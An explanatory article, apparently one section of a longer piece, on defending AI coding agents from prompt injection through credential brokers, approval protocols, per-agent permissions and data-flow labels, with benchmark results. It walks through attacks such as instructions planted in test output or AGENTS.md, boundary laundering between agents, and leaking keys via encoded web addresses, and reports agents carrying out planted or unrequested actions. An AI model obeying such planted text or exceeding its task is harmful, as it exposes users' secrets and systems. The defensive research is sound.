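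In *MCP's Identity Crisis*, peteski22 (2025) objected that MCP forbade passthrough without providing a standard way for a server to sign in to the service behind it, and argued that even official servers could not comply. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also makes authorization optional. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 MCP servers on the public internet, in which more than 40% offered tools without any sign-in. The study also found at least one authentication flaw in each of the 119 servers it tested that used OAuth.

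### A test of delegation in agent frameworks

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker completely controls the model's output. They ask whether the rest of the system still prevents misuse of an agent's legitimate authority, reuse of a stolen token, access beyond what the task requires, and a compromised subagent with too much access.

Dantuluri and Sundi examined MCP's authorization rules and three frameworks for building agents: LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. By default, none of the three frameworks limited what a hijacked agent could do with its tools. MCP partly protected against token reuse because it ties each token to one server. None of the frameworks is presented as an authorization system, so the results mean that developers have to add these controls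 themselves.

They also rated nine standards against eight requirements. In the table, OpenID Connect is a sign-in standard built on OAuth, and SPIFFE gives programs identities that renew automatically. Macaroons and Biscuit are tokens that any holder can restrict further, but no holder can remove existing restrictions.

| Requirement | Standards that meet it directly, in Dantuluri and Sundi's view |
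|---|---|
| Trace each token back to the user | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Narrow the scope at each step | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Bind the token to its holder | SPIFFE, RFC 8705, DPoP |
| Short lifetime | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Replace keys automatically | SPIFFE |
| Revoke access promptly | None |
| Record every sensitive action | None |
| Make decisions outside the model | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

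No standard covers the whole list, so a developer has to combine several. The ratings are judgments, and some are inconsistent. For example, MCP gets partial credit for revocation in the comparison of frameworks but none in the comparison of standards.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker of about 160 lines that issues narrower tokens and checks every tool call. They simulated 2,000 cases of a compromised subagent in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. The subagent could reach all 8,100 with an ordinary bearer token, but an average of 1.5 with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible next to a call to a language model.

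The figure of 1.5 is just the average number of actions per simulated task, because the broker permits exactly those actions. A real developer would have to work out which actions a subagent needs and would sometimes permit too many. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, but these were random or altered, and a standard cryptographic signature should stop such tokens anyway. No test used a live model. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code.

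The claim that the broker blocks misuse of legitimate authority holds only for permissions outside the agent's task. The broker can stop a hijacked agent from using those, but it permits a harmful action that falls within the 1.5 permissions the task requires.

### Approving one exact operation

Yu and colleagues designed *SUDP* (Secret-Use Delegation Protocol) so that an agent can only propose an operation that uses a secret. The user approves the operation with a *passkey*, a sign-in key that stays inside a phone, computer or security key. A *custodian*, a type of broker, then carries out the operation.

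Suppose a customer of the online shop has asked for a $40 refund, and the developer wants the agent to arrange it.

1. During set-up, the developer registers a passkey with the custodian. The custodian encrypts the payment key so that it can decrypt it only with help from the passkey.
2. The agent proposes the refund, using a reference in place of the payment key.
3. The custodian describes the operation in a standard form, *o*, which includes the amount, the recipient and an expiry time. It sends *o* to the developer's device with a random value, *r*, that works only once.
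4. The device displays the operation. If the developer approves, the passkey signs the approval and helps produce the key that unlocks the payment key. The device sends both to the custodian over an encrypted channel.
5. The custodian checks that *r* is unused, that the approval has not expired and that the signature matches the operation.
6. The custodian decrypts the payment key, makes the refund and returns the result to the agent. It then erases the unlocking key and the decrypted payment key from its memory.

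The passkey signs the value

*β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))*

where *H* is a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint, ‖ joins pieces of data, and the label is fixed text that identifies the purpose. If a hijacked agent changes the amount from $40 to $4,000 after the approval, *H(o)* changes, so *β* changes too and the signature no longer matches. If it submits the original approval again, the custodian rejects it because *r* has already been used.

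Yu and colleagues define seven properties for such a system:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Authorization verifiability | Every operation has an approval that traces back to the user |
| Operation binding | An approval covers only the operation that the user approved |
| Use boundedness | Nobody can exceed the approved time or number of uses |
| Confidentiality under requester compromise | A hijacked agent cannot obtain the secret |
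| Confidentiality under storage breach | A thief who copies the custodian's stored data cannot recover the secret |
| Confidentiality under runtime-memory compromise | A thief who reads the custodian's memory during an operation cannot recover the secret |
| Rotation forward secrecy | A secret stolen in one period gives no access in another |

Yu and colleagues argue that SUDP provides all of these except memory protection. The custodian must decrypt the payment key to use it, so malicious code inside the custodian could read it at that moment. Preventing this requires special hardware that isolates the custodian's memory from other software. The last property also requires the payment provider to let the developer replace and revoke old keys.

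The proofs assume that the cryptography is sound, the passkey and the developer's device are secure, and each one-time value works only once. They also assume that *o* contains everything that affects what the operation can do, the device displays all of *o* correctly, and the custodian does nothing beyond what *o* specifies. Making sure *o* is complete may be difficult, because someone has to check it for every service. If a provider's refund function has an optional field for a different recipient and *o* omits it, a hijacked agent could fill in that field without the developer seeing it.

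In Yu and colleagues' tests, a complete request took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call with a bearer credential. The tests simulated the passkey in software, so the first figure excludes the time the user needs to read and approve the operation, which would usually be far longer. Yu and colleagues leave the burden of approvals in realistic work for later research.

SUDP can also use a *standing grant*, which lets an agent repeat an operation until the grant expires. This suits frequent, low-risk actions such as reading an inbox. But the custodian has to keep the unlocking key until then, which gives an attacker more time to steal it from memory. A hijacked agent can also use the grant without asking again.

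### Theft and misuse

A broker can prevent a hijacked agent from stealing the payment key, but the agent may still be able to misuse the key through the broker. If the broker permits refunds, the agent can request one for the attacker's order, and the broker will add the key as usual. The broker may not be able to tell this request from a legitimate one.

An agent can also leak data through a permitted service, as in the Antigravity demonstration. If the broker lets the agent post to any repository on the code host, the agent could put customer records in a public bug report using the login the broker supplies. The same problem arises when a standing grant or a delegated token allows more than the task requires.

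Preventing theft is still worthwhile, because misuse through the broker ends when the agent's access ends, and the broker can limit and record it. For example, if the broker allows at most five refunds a day of up to $40 each, an attacker can take at most $200 a day through it, and the broker logs each refund.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes how likely a failure is from how much damage it could do. A broker reduces only the damage, and not by much if it allows nearly everything the key allows.

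The developer can make misuse less harmful by offering *narrow operations* instead of general access to the provider. For refunds, the agent could supply only an order number. The broker would look up the order, confirm that the customer had returned the goods, and refund the full payment to the original card. A hijacked agent could not choose the amount or the recipient. An attacker who had bought something could still get a refund, but only after returning the item.

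Narrow operations take work to build, and the agent fails when it needs one that nobody has built. They suit tasks that a company repeats, such as refunds, better than a developer's first attempt to connect a new payment provider. Using a test account for that attempt limits the harm that broader access can cause.

Confirmation is useful for the operations that remain harmful, if the user can understand the request. A refund is easy to check because its amount and recipient fit on a phone screen, but a code upload is harder to judge. SUDP can include a fingerprint of the new code in the approval so that the agent cannot replace the code afterwards. The developer still has to read the code to know whether it is safe. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol will carry out a dangerous operation if the user approves it.

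Frequent confirmation also conflicts with the reason for using autonomous agents. At the highest level of autonomy that Jha and colleagues describe, the human only sets policies and handles exceptions. Apache Magpie compromises by requiring explicit approval only for actions that other people will see, such as uploading code or opening a request to merge it.

In the payment task, the broker could let the agent read test payments and make a limited number of test purchases without asking the developer. The developer would have to approve the exact order and amount of each refund to a real customer. The broker would refuse all requests for new API keys, because even one new key would let the attacker bypass the broker.

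## Setting permissions for each agent and each data flow

A broker controls requests that use a key, but many of an agent's actions don't go through the broker. An agent that edits the shop's checkout page also opens files, runs tests and starts other programs. Each of these actions needs a rule, and the right rule can depend on which agent is acting, where its data came from and what has already happened in the session.

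### Rules outside the model

A developer can instruct a subagent never to open the settings file, but a model misled by a hostile page may open it anyway. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) contrasts approval rules in a prompt with rules in a separate program that receives every tool call before it runs. If the host program checks calls this way, it can refuse a forbidden call no matter what text led to it. The host must be able to block the call, because logging alone doesn't prevent it.

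Stating the scope of the work in the prompt can prevent accidents. Rashidi cites a benchmark of harmless tasks in which Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt included such a statement. The rate rose to 17.1% when the testers removed it. However, an attacker can also add instructions to the prompt.

Many developers restrict agents with a *denylist*, which names forbidden commands and permits the rest. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 denylists from GitHub. An automated search found ways around 69.0% to 98.6% of them, depending on the type of bypass. There are too many ways to write the same action in a shell for anyone to list them all. An *allowlist*, which permits only the commands it names, fails more safely because a missing entry stops the task instead of letting an attack through.

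Asking a second model to judge each tool call is slow and can block too much. Hegelich and colleagues gave 252 prepared calls to a small local model, which blocked all 132 attacks but also 118 of the 120 harmless calls. The model took about 142 milliseconds per call, while their fixed rules took about 0.03. The rules blocked no harmless calls but missed eight attacks before the researchers added rules for some of those. The researchers expect a larger model to block far fewer harmless calls. They wrote both the rules and the test cases, so the comparison is better evidence of speed than of accuracy in real use.

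### Files, commands and network connections

An attacker can often get around a rule for one channel by using another. For example, Antigravity's terminal printed a file that its file tool refused to open. The host therefore needs rules that cover files, commands and the network together. The checks in this table follow those that Hegelich and colleagues describe.

| Channel | How an agent can get past a simple rule | What the host can check instead |
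|---|---|---|
| Files | A link inside the project leads to a file outside it | The file's real location, after following every link |
| Commands | A permitted program starts a forbidden one, as the search tool `find` can | The program and its options, with secrets removed from its environment |
| Network | A site's name leads to a public address during the check and a private one afterwards | The address itself, which the host looks up once and then uses for the connection |
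| Shared files | One agent saves a secret and another sends it out | Where the file's contents came from |

Checking tool calls is not enough when a call runs other code. A test command such as `pytest` loads the project's own files, so an agent allowed to run it can also run any code in those files. The operating system has to confine the test process in a sandbox that limits which folders it can open and which network addresses it can reach.

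Sandboxes have flaws too. Rashidi confirmed one, since fixed, in runc, a program that many containers depend on. The flaw let a specially built container reach the host machine's files. None of the 11 papers he reviewed on sandboxes and permission systems compared the two on the same attacks, so it is unclear which prevents more of them. Developers have good reason to use both, since each covers gaps in the other.

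### Separate permissions for each agent

Host rules often apply to a whole task. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, argue that a single policy for the task cannot give two agents different authority. If agent *i* needs the permissions *Pᵢ*, a policy that lets all *n* agents work must contain at least

*P = P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ*

and every agent then has all of *P*.

In the paper's example, a developer asks a coding tool to fix some failing tests. A *runner* agent runs the tests and a *patcher* agent edits the code. An attacker has tampered with a test so that its output includes a false maintenance notice with an instruction to put a new signing key in a source file. The attacker knows this key and could use it to forge sign-in tokens. If both agents share one policy, the runner can make the change after reading the notice, because the policy has to let the patcher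 edit source files. A denylist would not prevent this either, since the file looks like any other source file.

Their system, CapScope, gives the runner permission to run tests and the patcher permission to edit. It works in four steps:

1. Before any agent opens a file, a separate model call receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files, without their contents. It predicts which permissions the task needs.
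2. Ordinary code checks the prediction and fixes it as the upper limit for the task.
3. When the *orchestrator*, CapScope's parent agent, starts a subagent, it requests permissions for it. The code grants only those within the limit.
4. Before each tool call, the code looks up the permissions of the agent that made the call and blocks anything they do not cover.

Each permission combines a type of action (read, write or run) with a condition, such as "only files under `src/`". If *D* is the task's limit and *C* is the set of permissions that the orchestrator requests, the subagent receives

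*Σ = { c ∈ C : c ⪯ d for some d ∈ D }*

where *c ⪯ d* means that *c* permits nothing that *d* does not. For commands, CapScope splits a combined command into its parts and checks each one, so an agent cannot attach a second command to a permitted test run.

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. In each run, they planted an instruction in one of five places: the README, the AGENTS.md instruction file, a skill, a source comment or the test output. The instruction was to do something that the repair didn't need but that could be reasonable in another task, such as running a project script. They tested each combination of project and place three times under each of four sets of rules, for a total of 300 runs. All runs used the model qwen3.5-flash and the same four agents.

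| Rules | Planted action carried out | Bug fixed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 (62.7%) | 72 of 75 (96.0%) | 145 s |
| One fixed denylist for every task | 46 of 75 (61.3%) | 70 of 75 (93.3%) | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 (44.0%) | 68 of 75 (90.7%) | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 (4.0%) | 68 of 75 (90.7%) | 316 s |

The last two rows matter most because both policies came from the developer's request before any agent had read hostile text. Dividing the permissions among the agents reduced successful attacks from 33 to 3 without reducing the number of repairs. The model was still easy to mislead. It proposed the planted action in 34 of the CapScope runs, but the host blocked it in nearly all of them.

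All three remaining attacks came through AGENTS.md, which the orchestrator normally reads first. Bouras and colleagues explain that some permissions were broader than the subtask required, and that planted text could influence the subtask the orchestrator wrote, so that a subagent received the permission the attacker wanted. An agent that grants permissions should therefore read as little untrusted text as possible.

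Seven repairs failed under CapScope. Two failed because the first model call did not account for the need to edit source code. In two others, the runner found the right fix, but the fix never reached the patcher. The last three had working code but ran out of time. Runs with CapScope also took more than twice as long as runs without rules, partly because misled agents kept retrying calls that the host had refused.

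These are small repairs with one model. An attacker who knew the roles could ask the patcher for a harmful edit that its permissions allow. CapScope also does not protect secrets, because an agent may copy data from any file it can read to any file it can write, and permitted search commands can look outside the folders that the file tool can open.

### A program with labelled values

To protect secrets, the host has to track data as well as actions. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds data tracking to the Dual LLM pattern. The privileged model writes a short program from the user's request before it can see any untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and labels every value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the labels record where a value came from (its *sources*) and who may see it (its *readers*).

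Suppose the developer asks the agent to email the shop's test results to the support address in the payment guide. The privileged model could write this simplified program:

```python
guide = fetch_page("https://provider.example/guide")
contact = ask_quarantined_model("Find the support address", guide)
results = read_file("test-results.txt")
send_email(to=contact, body=results)
```

| Value | Sources | Readers |
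|---|---|---|
| `guide` | The provider's website | Anyone |
| `contact` | The provider's website, through the quarantined model | Anyone |
| `results` | The shop's project | The developer's team |

A malicious guide can put the attacker's address in `contact`, but it cannot add a line that opens the settings file, because the program is written before the interpreter fetches the guide. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy, which might require the recipient to be one of the readers of `body`. The attacker is not one of those readers, so the interpreter blocks the email.

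This policy also stops the email if the guide is legitimate, because the provider's support team is not among the readers either. The developer would have to approve the address or add the provider's domain to the readers in advance. With the second option, the interpreter would still stop an email to any other domain.

When the program combines values *x* and *y* into *z*, a safe rule for the labels is

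*sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)*

*readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)*

so a summary of the guide and the test results would be readable only by the developer's team. The labels do not make a value correct. If a program branches on something in the guide, a hostile guide can also choose which branch runs, although it can't create a new one.

### Integrity and confidentiality labels

FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels data by *integrity* (whether an outsider could have influenced it) and *confidentiality* (who may see it). The payment guide is public and has low integrity, while the shop's payment records are private and have high integrity. A report based on both is private and has low integrity. Policies could then block a refund if its amount came from low-integrity data, and block posting private data on a public site.

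FIDES tracks the labels while the agent works. It can also hide selected information from the model that plans the next step, so one untrusted page doesn't have to lower the integrity of everything that follows. It guarantees secrecy only for *explicit* flows, in which the agent copies a secret or computes something from it. An outsider might still learn a little about the secret from which action the agent takes.

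Researchers tested CaMeL and FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and workplace-chat tasks with planted instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as substantially more secure on this benchmark than limiting the agent's tools, marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after that text, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. The FIDES paper reports that FIDES performed a wide range of tasks securely with a "modest loss in utility". AgentDojo does not measure how often an agent can repair a program, a task in which the agent often cannot plan its next edit until it has seen an error message.

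Coarse labels could make an agent useless for coding. Hegelich and colleagues compared three policies on 12 attacks and 12 ordinary jobs, each with five steps.

| Policy | Attacks blocked | Ordinary jobs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Check each action separately | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Restrict the agent after it reads anything untrusted | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Separate labels for trust and secrecy, including on shared files | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

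In one attack that the first policy missed, an agent read a secret and saved it in encoded form in a notes file. Another agent read the notes and sent them to a permitted website. The first policy allowed each action on its own. The second policy stopped this attack, but it also stopped agents from editing code or running tests after reading a bug report, and ten of the ordinary jobs began with reading one.

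The third policy avoids the problem by raising the trust label when the agent turns a bug report into a summary. The agent may then edit code and run tests offline, but it still cannot use the network or run arbitrary commands. The higher label is questionable, because a summary can repeat planted instructions, as most summaries did in the OpenClaw experiment. The offline limit protects secrets more than the label change does. Hegelich and colleagues prepared the sequence of calls in every case, so the cases do not show how a live agent would behave.

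### When labels stop at the next agent

CaMeL's protection can fail when one protected agent delegates to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the parent treated the planted text as untrusted data and kept to their programs. But the parent put the summary in its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, and its privileged model wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

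They call this *boundary laundering*, because the text loses its untrusted label at the boundary between agents. In their formal analysis, protecting each agent separately almost never guarantees that the whole system's actions follow from the user's request. Under mild assumptions, it fails to guarantee this in any system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted results.

Multi-CaMeL, the proposed remedy, has separate channels for instructions and data. The parent agent can write "send this summary to Julie" in the instruction channel and attach the summary and its labels in the data channel. The receiving agent's privileged model never reads the summary.

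On an extended version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% is small, so the evidence for multi-CaMeL comes mainly from the paper's own attack and analysis. The systems tested had no data policies and relied only on separating instructions from data. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

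In coding tools, the parent agent's task message and the subagent's report are usually free text with no labels, so a hostile instruction could pass between agents in these messages even if each agent tracked its own data perfectly.

### Plans for using a screen

CaMeL is harder to apply to an agent that operates a browser or desktop, because the agent usually looks at the screen before choosing each click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the privileged model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for all the expected screen contents. A page cannot add steps to the plan, but it can mislead the model that reads the screen and so steer the agent into a harmful branch, such as one that leads to a malicious website.

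A page can also change what a fixed step does. In *Secure-CUA* (2026), misleading text on a forum page caused the screen-reading model to give the program the position of the wrong button.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes another approach, a system by Nikolić and colleagues that hides the untrusted parts of a page from the main agent by replacing them with labelled placeholders. A quarantined model can answer questions about the hidden parts, but only with true or false, a number, a date or a choice from a list. Someone still has to decide which parts are untrusted. Rules that list the trusted parts are safer than rules that list the untrusted ones, because a missing rule then hides trusted content instead of exposing the agent to hostile text.

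### Forbidden combinations of actions

Labels require the host to track every value, which is difficult when a model mixes many sources in one context window. Muruaga proposes a coarser method that tracks only which types of action have occurred. For example, an agent may be allowed to read private documents or send email, but not both in one session.

His system checks each proposed action *a* against six conditions:

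*Admissible(a) ⇔ C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ C₃ ∧ C₄ ∧ C₅ ∧ C₆*

1. **Identity:** a known agent in the chain of delegation is making the request.
2. **Scope:** the agent has permission for the action, the action would not complete a forbidden combination, and the session stays within limits such as the number of irreversible actions.
3. **Context:** the request belongs to this task and to the current version of the policy.
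4. **Approval:** a high-impact action has a single-use approval that covers exactly that action.
5. **Record:** the system can log the action before carrying it out.
6. **Intent:** the action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

The system refuses an action if any condition fails. When two types of action are a forbidden pair, the system refuses either one if the other has already occurred. A subagent inherits all its parent's forbidden pairs and may receive more. Longer sequences can also be forbidden, such as reading a document, saving a copy and then sending the copy to a colleague.

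Muruaga tested the system on AgentDojo as if an attacker already controlled the model. For each of 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack, the test inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate call, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would resist the attack. A separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 measured how many tasks the agent still completed, with simulated human approval where the rules required it.

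| AgentDojo tasks | Exfiltration without rules | Exfiltration with rules | Tasks completed without rules | Tasks completed with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 90.0% | 0% | 96.2% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 75.0% | 0% | 68.8% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 90.0% | 0% | 59.8% | 60.0% |
| Workplace chat | 100% | 0% | 73.0% | 60.0% |

In the banking tasks, exfiltration meant sending money out. Across all four groups, the agent's task completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points, or by 13.9 points without the simulated approval. The rules worked less well against other harm. The success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of manipulation, such as creating false calendar events, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Creating a false event is the same type of action as creating a real one, so the system often cannot distinguish them.

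The zero depends on whether someone has classified every tool correctly and listed every dangerous pair. In another benchmark, the classifier labeled two data-export tools as tools that only write files, so the ban on reading and then sending did not apply to them, and 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded. Muruaga found that the correct label would have blocked both tools. On a third benchmark, removing one pair from the list raised data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

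Classification would be even harder in a coding tool. Muruaga's method assigns each tool to one type of action, but a shell can read, write, delete and send data. The host would have to classify every command instead, and could make the same mistakes that undermine denylists.

A user may also need two actions that Muruaga's system forbids in combination, such as reading private records and emailing someone outside the company. If the declared task requires both, the system can lift the ban for that session, but it then cannot distinguish the right recipient from the wrong one. CaMeL's labels might make that possible. An attacker can also avoid the ban by splitting the two actions between sessions, because each session starts with an empty history.

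Muruaga, an independent researcher, is the paper's only author. He designed the attacks that target his system's rules, and nobody has checked his proofs by machine, but he has published the code and data. He compared his system with Progent, which checks each tool call against rules without looking at earlier actions. Progent also stopped every attack in that test, and its agents completed about 1.6 percentage points more tasks. The AgentDojo results are therefore good evidence for enforcing rules outside the model, but little evidence that tracking combinations adds protection.

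### Tests in software repositories

In November 2026, Jha and colleagues wrote that researchers had tested the isolation of untrusted content mainly on general-purpose tasks, not on repositories, where instructions and data are mixed. They consider reliably separating the two in coding an open problem. Their literature search ended in August, so it would have missed CapScope.

The claim is too strong if taken literally. In 2025, Jacob and colleagues had already tested typed handoffs on bug fixing, where they stopped every attack but also prevented about a third of the repairs. CapScope lost only 4 repairs out of 72. The bugs in its test were simpler, and it restricted what each agent could do without hiding the bug's explanation from the agent fixing it. Planted text could therefore still influence any edit that agent was allowed to make.

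Jha and colleagues are right about much of what coding tools now do. But neither experiment included attackers who revised their text after studying the defence, or an agent that followed documentation from the open web, added a package and tested the result in a browser. The payment task requires all three of those steps, so the design below has no measured attack success rate.

### A coding tool with four agents

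Suppose the developer divides the payment task among a planner, a web reader, a coder and a browser tester. The host stores these rules where no agent can change them. The network column covers the agents' tools, because the host handles the connection to the model vendor.

| Agent | Inputs | Tools | Network | Credentials | Permitted report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The developer's request, file names and the other agents' reports | Starting the other three agents | None | None | Progress and questions, to the developer |
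| Web reader | The payment guide and other public pages | Fetching pages | Public websites, through a proxy | None | Sign-in method, a package from a checked list, and whether the provider sends payment notifications |
| Coder | The planner's task and a clean copy of the project without `.env` | Reading and editing source and test files, running the tests | None | None | Pass or fail, to the planner; the changed code, to the developer |
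| Browser tester | The developer's test steps, the test shop and the provider's test dashboard | Clicking, typing and reading pages | Those two sites only | A test account, with the password filled in by a password manager | One result from a fixed list, such as "payment arrived" |

The planner reads no web pages or project files because it decides what the other agents do. The host does not load AGENTS.md into the planner's context because the attacks that remained under CapScope came through that file. The coder receives a copy, which the developer reviews. The host installs the chosen package at a fixed version before the coder starts.

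The test purchase needs a payment key, but none of the agents need one. The host runs the new checkout code in a separate sandbox whose only outside connection is to a broker. The broker adds a test key and permits only test purchases. The real payment key stays out of all of these sandboxes.

If the checked list has eight packages, the reader's report has only 32 possible values (two sign-in methods, eight packages, and yes or no for notifications), so the developer can check every one.

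### The Antigravity attack against this design

The table follows the steps of the Antigravity attack through the new design.

| Step in the attack | What happens here | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The guide misleads the agent that reads it | The web reader may still follow the hidden text | The reader reports false values |
| The agent prints `.env` in the terminal | The reader has no terminal, and the coder's copy has no `.env` | The coder finds a key that someone left in the source code |
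| A script encodes the keys for a web address | The reader cannot run scripts, and the coder's have no network access | Misleading code in the changes that the coder submits |
| The parent passes the address to a browser subagent | The host supplies the addresses, and the planner has no key to pass on | Misuse of a permitted address |
| The browser opens the logging site | The proxy refuses every site except the test shop and dashboard | A leak of test data through a page on those sites that outsiders can read |

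The hidden text still reaches a model, but that model has none of the project's secrets. The web reader can send anything in its context to any public site, so its task message should contain only the provider's name and the three questions. If the planner included the shop's unreleased plans in that message, a hostile page could extract them.

Text planted in a repository file could also lead the coder to make a harmful edit that its permissions allow. The damage would come when the code runs with real keys and customers' data, so a person should review the changes before the shop uses them, especially any that affect sign-in, payments or network requests.

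Outsiders may also be able to put text in the test shop or dashboard, for instance through a product review copied from the real site. They could use it to mislead the browser tester into making false purchases or reporting success when the checkout page is broken. Using invented data in the test shop removes most of these opportunities. Mistakes in the host's rules, the proxy or the sandbox could reopen any of the blocked routes.

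### Tasks that become harder

As with other typed handoffs, the coder gets none of the guide's explanations or code examples, which matters most when the provider is unfamiliar. Debugging is also harder. If the checkout page fails with an unusual message, the browser tester can report only that the purchase failed, so the developer has to pass the message to the coder.

Other routine work needs the developer too. The coder cannot add a package that nobody has checked or run tests that depend on a live service. The developer still has to set up the provider's real dashboard by hand. CapScope's design lets the user approve one additional permission in such cases, although Bouras and colleagues switched this off in their tests. Each approval should apply to a single agent and expire when the task ends.

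When the restrictions block necessary work, the developer can choose which one to relax. If the coder can read the full guide but stays offline and has no keys, the risk is bad code, which review and tests may catch. If it also has internet access, malicious instructions in the guide could cause it to send out the shop's source code. If it has the payment key as well, it could send out a working credential, and the design would protect against theft little better than Antigravity did.
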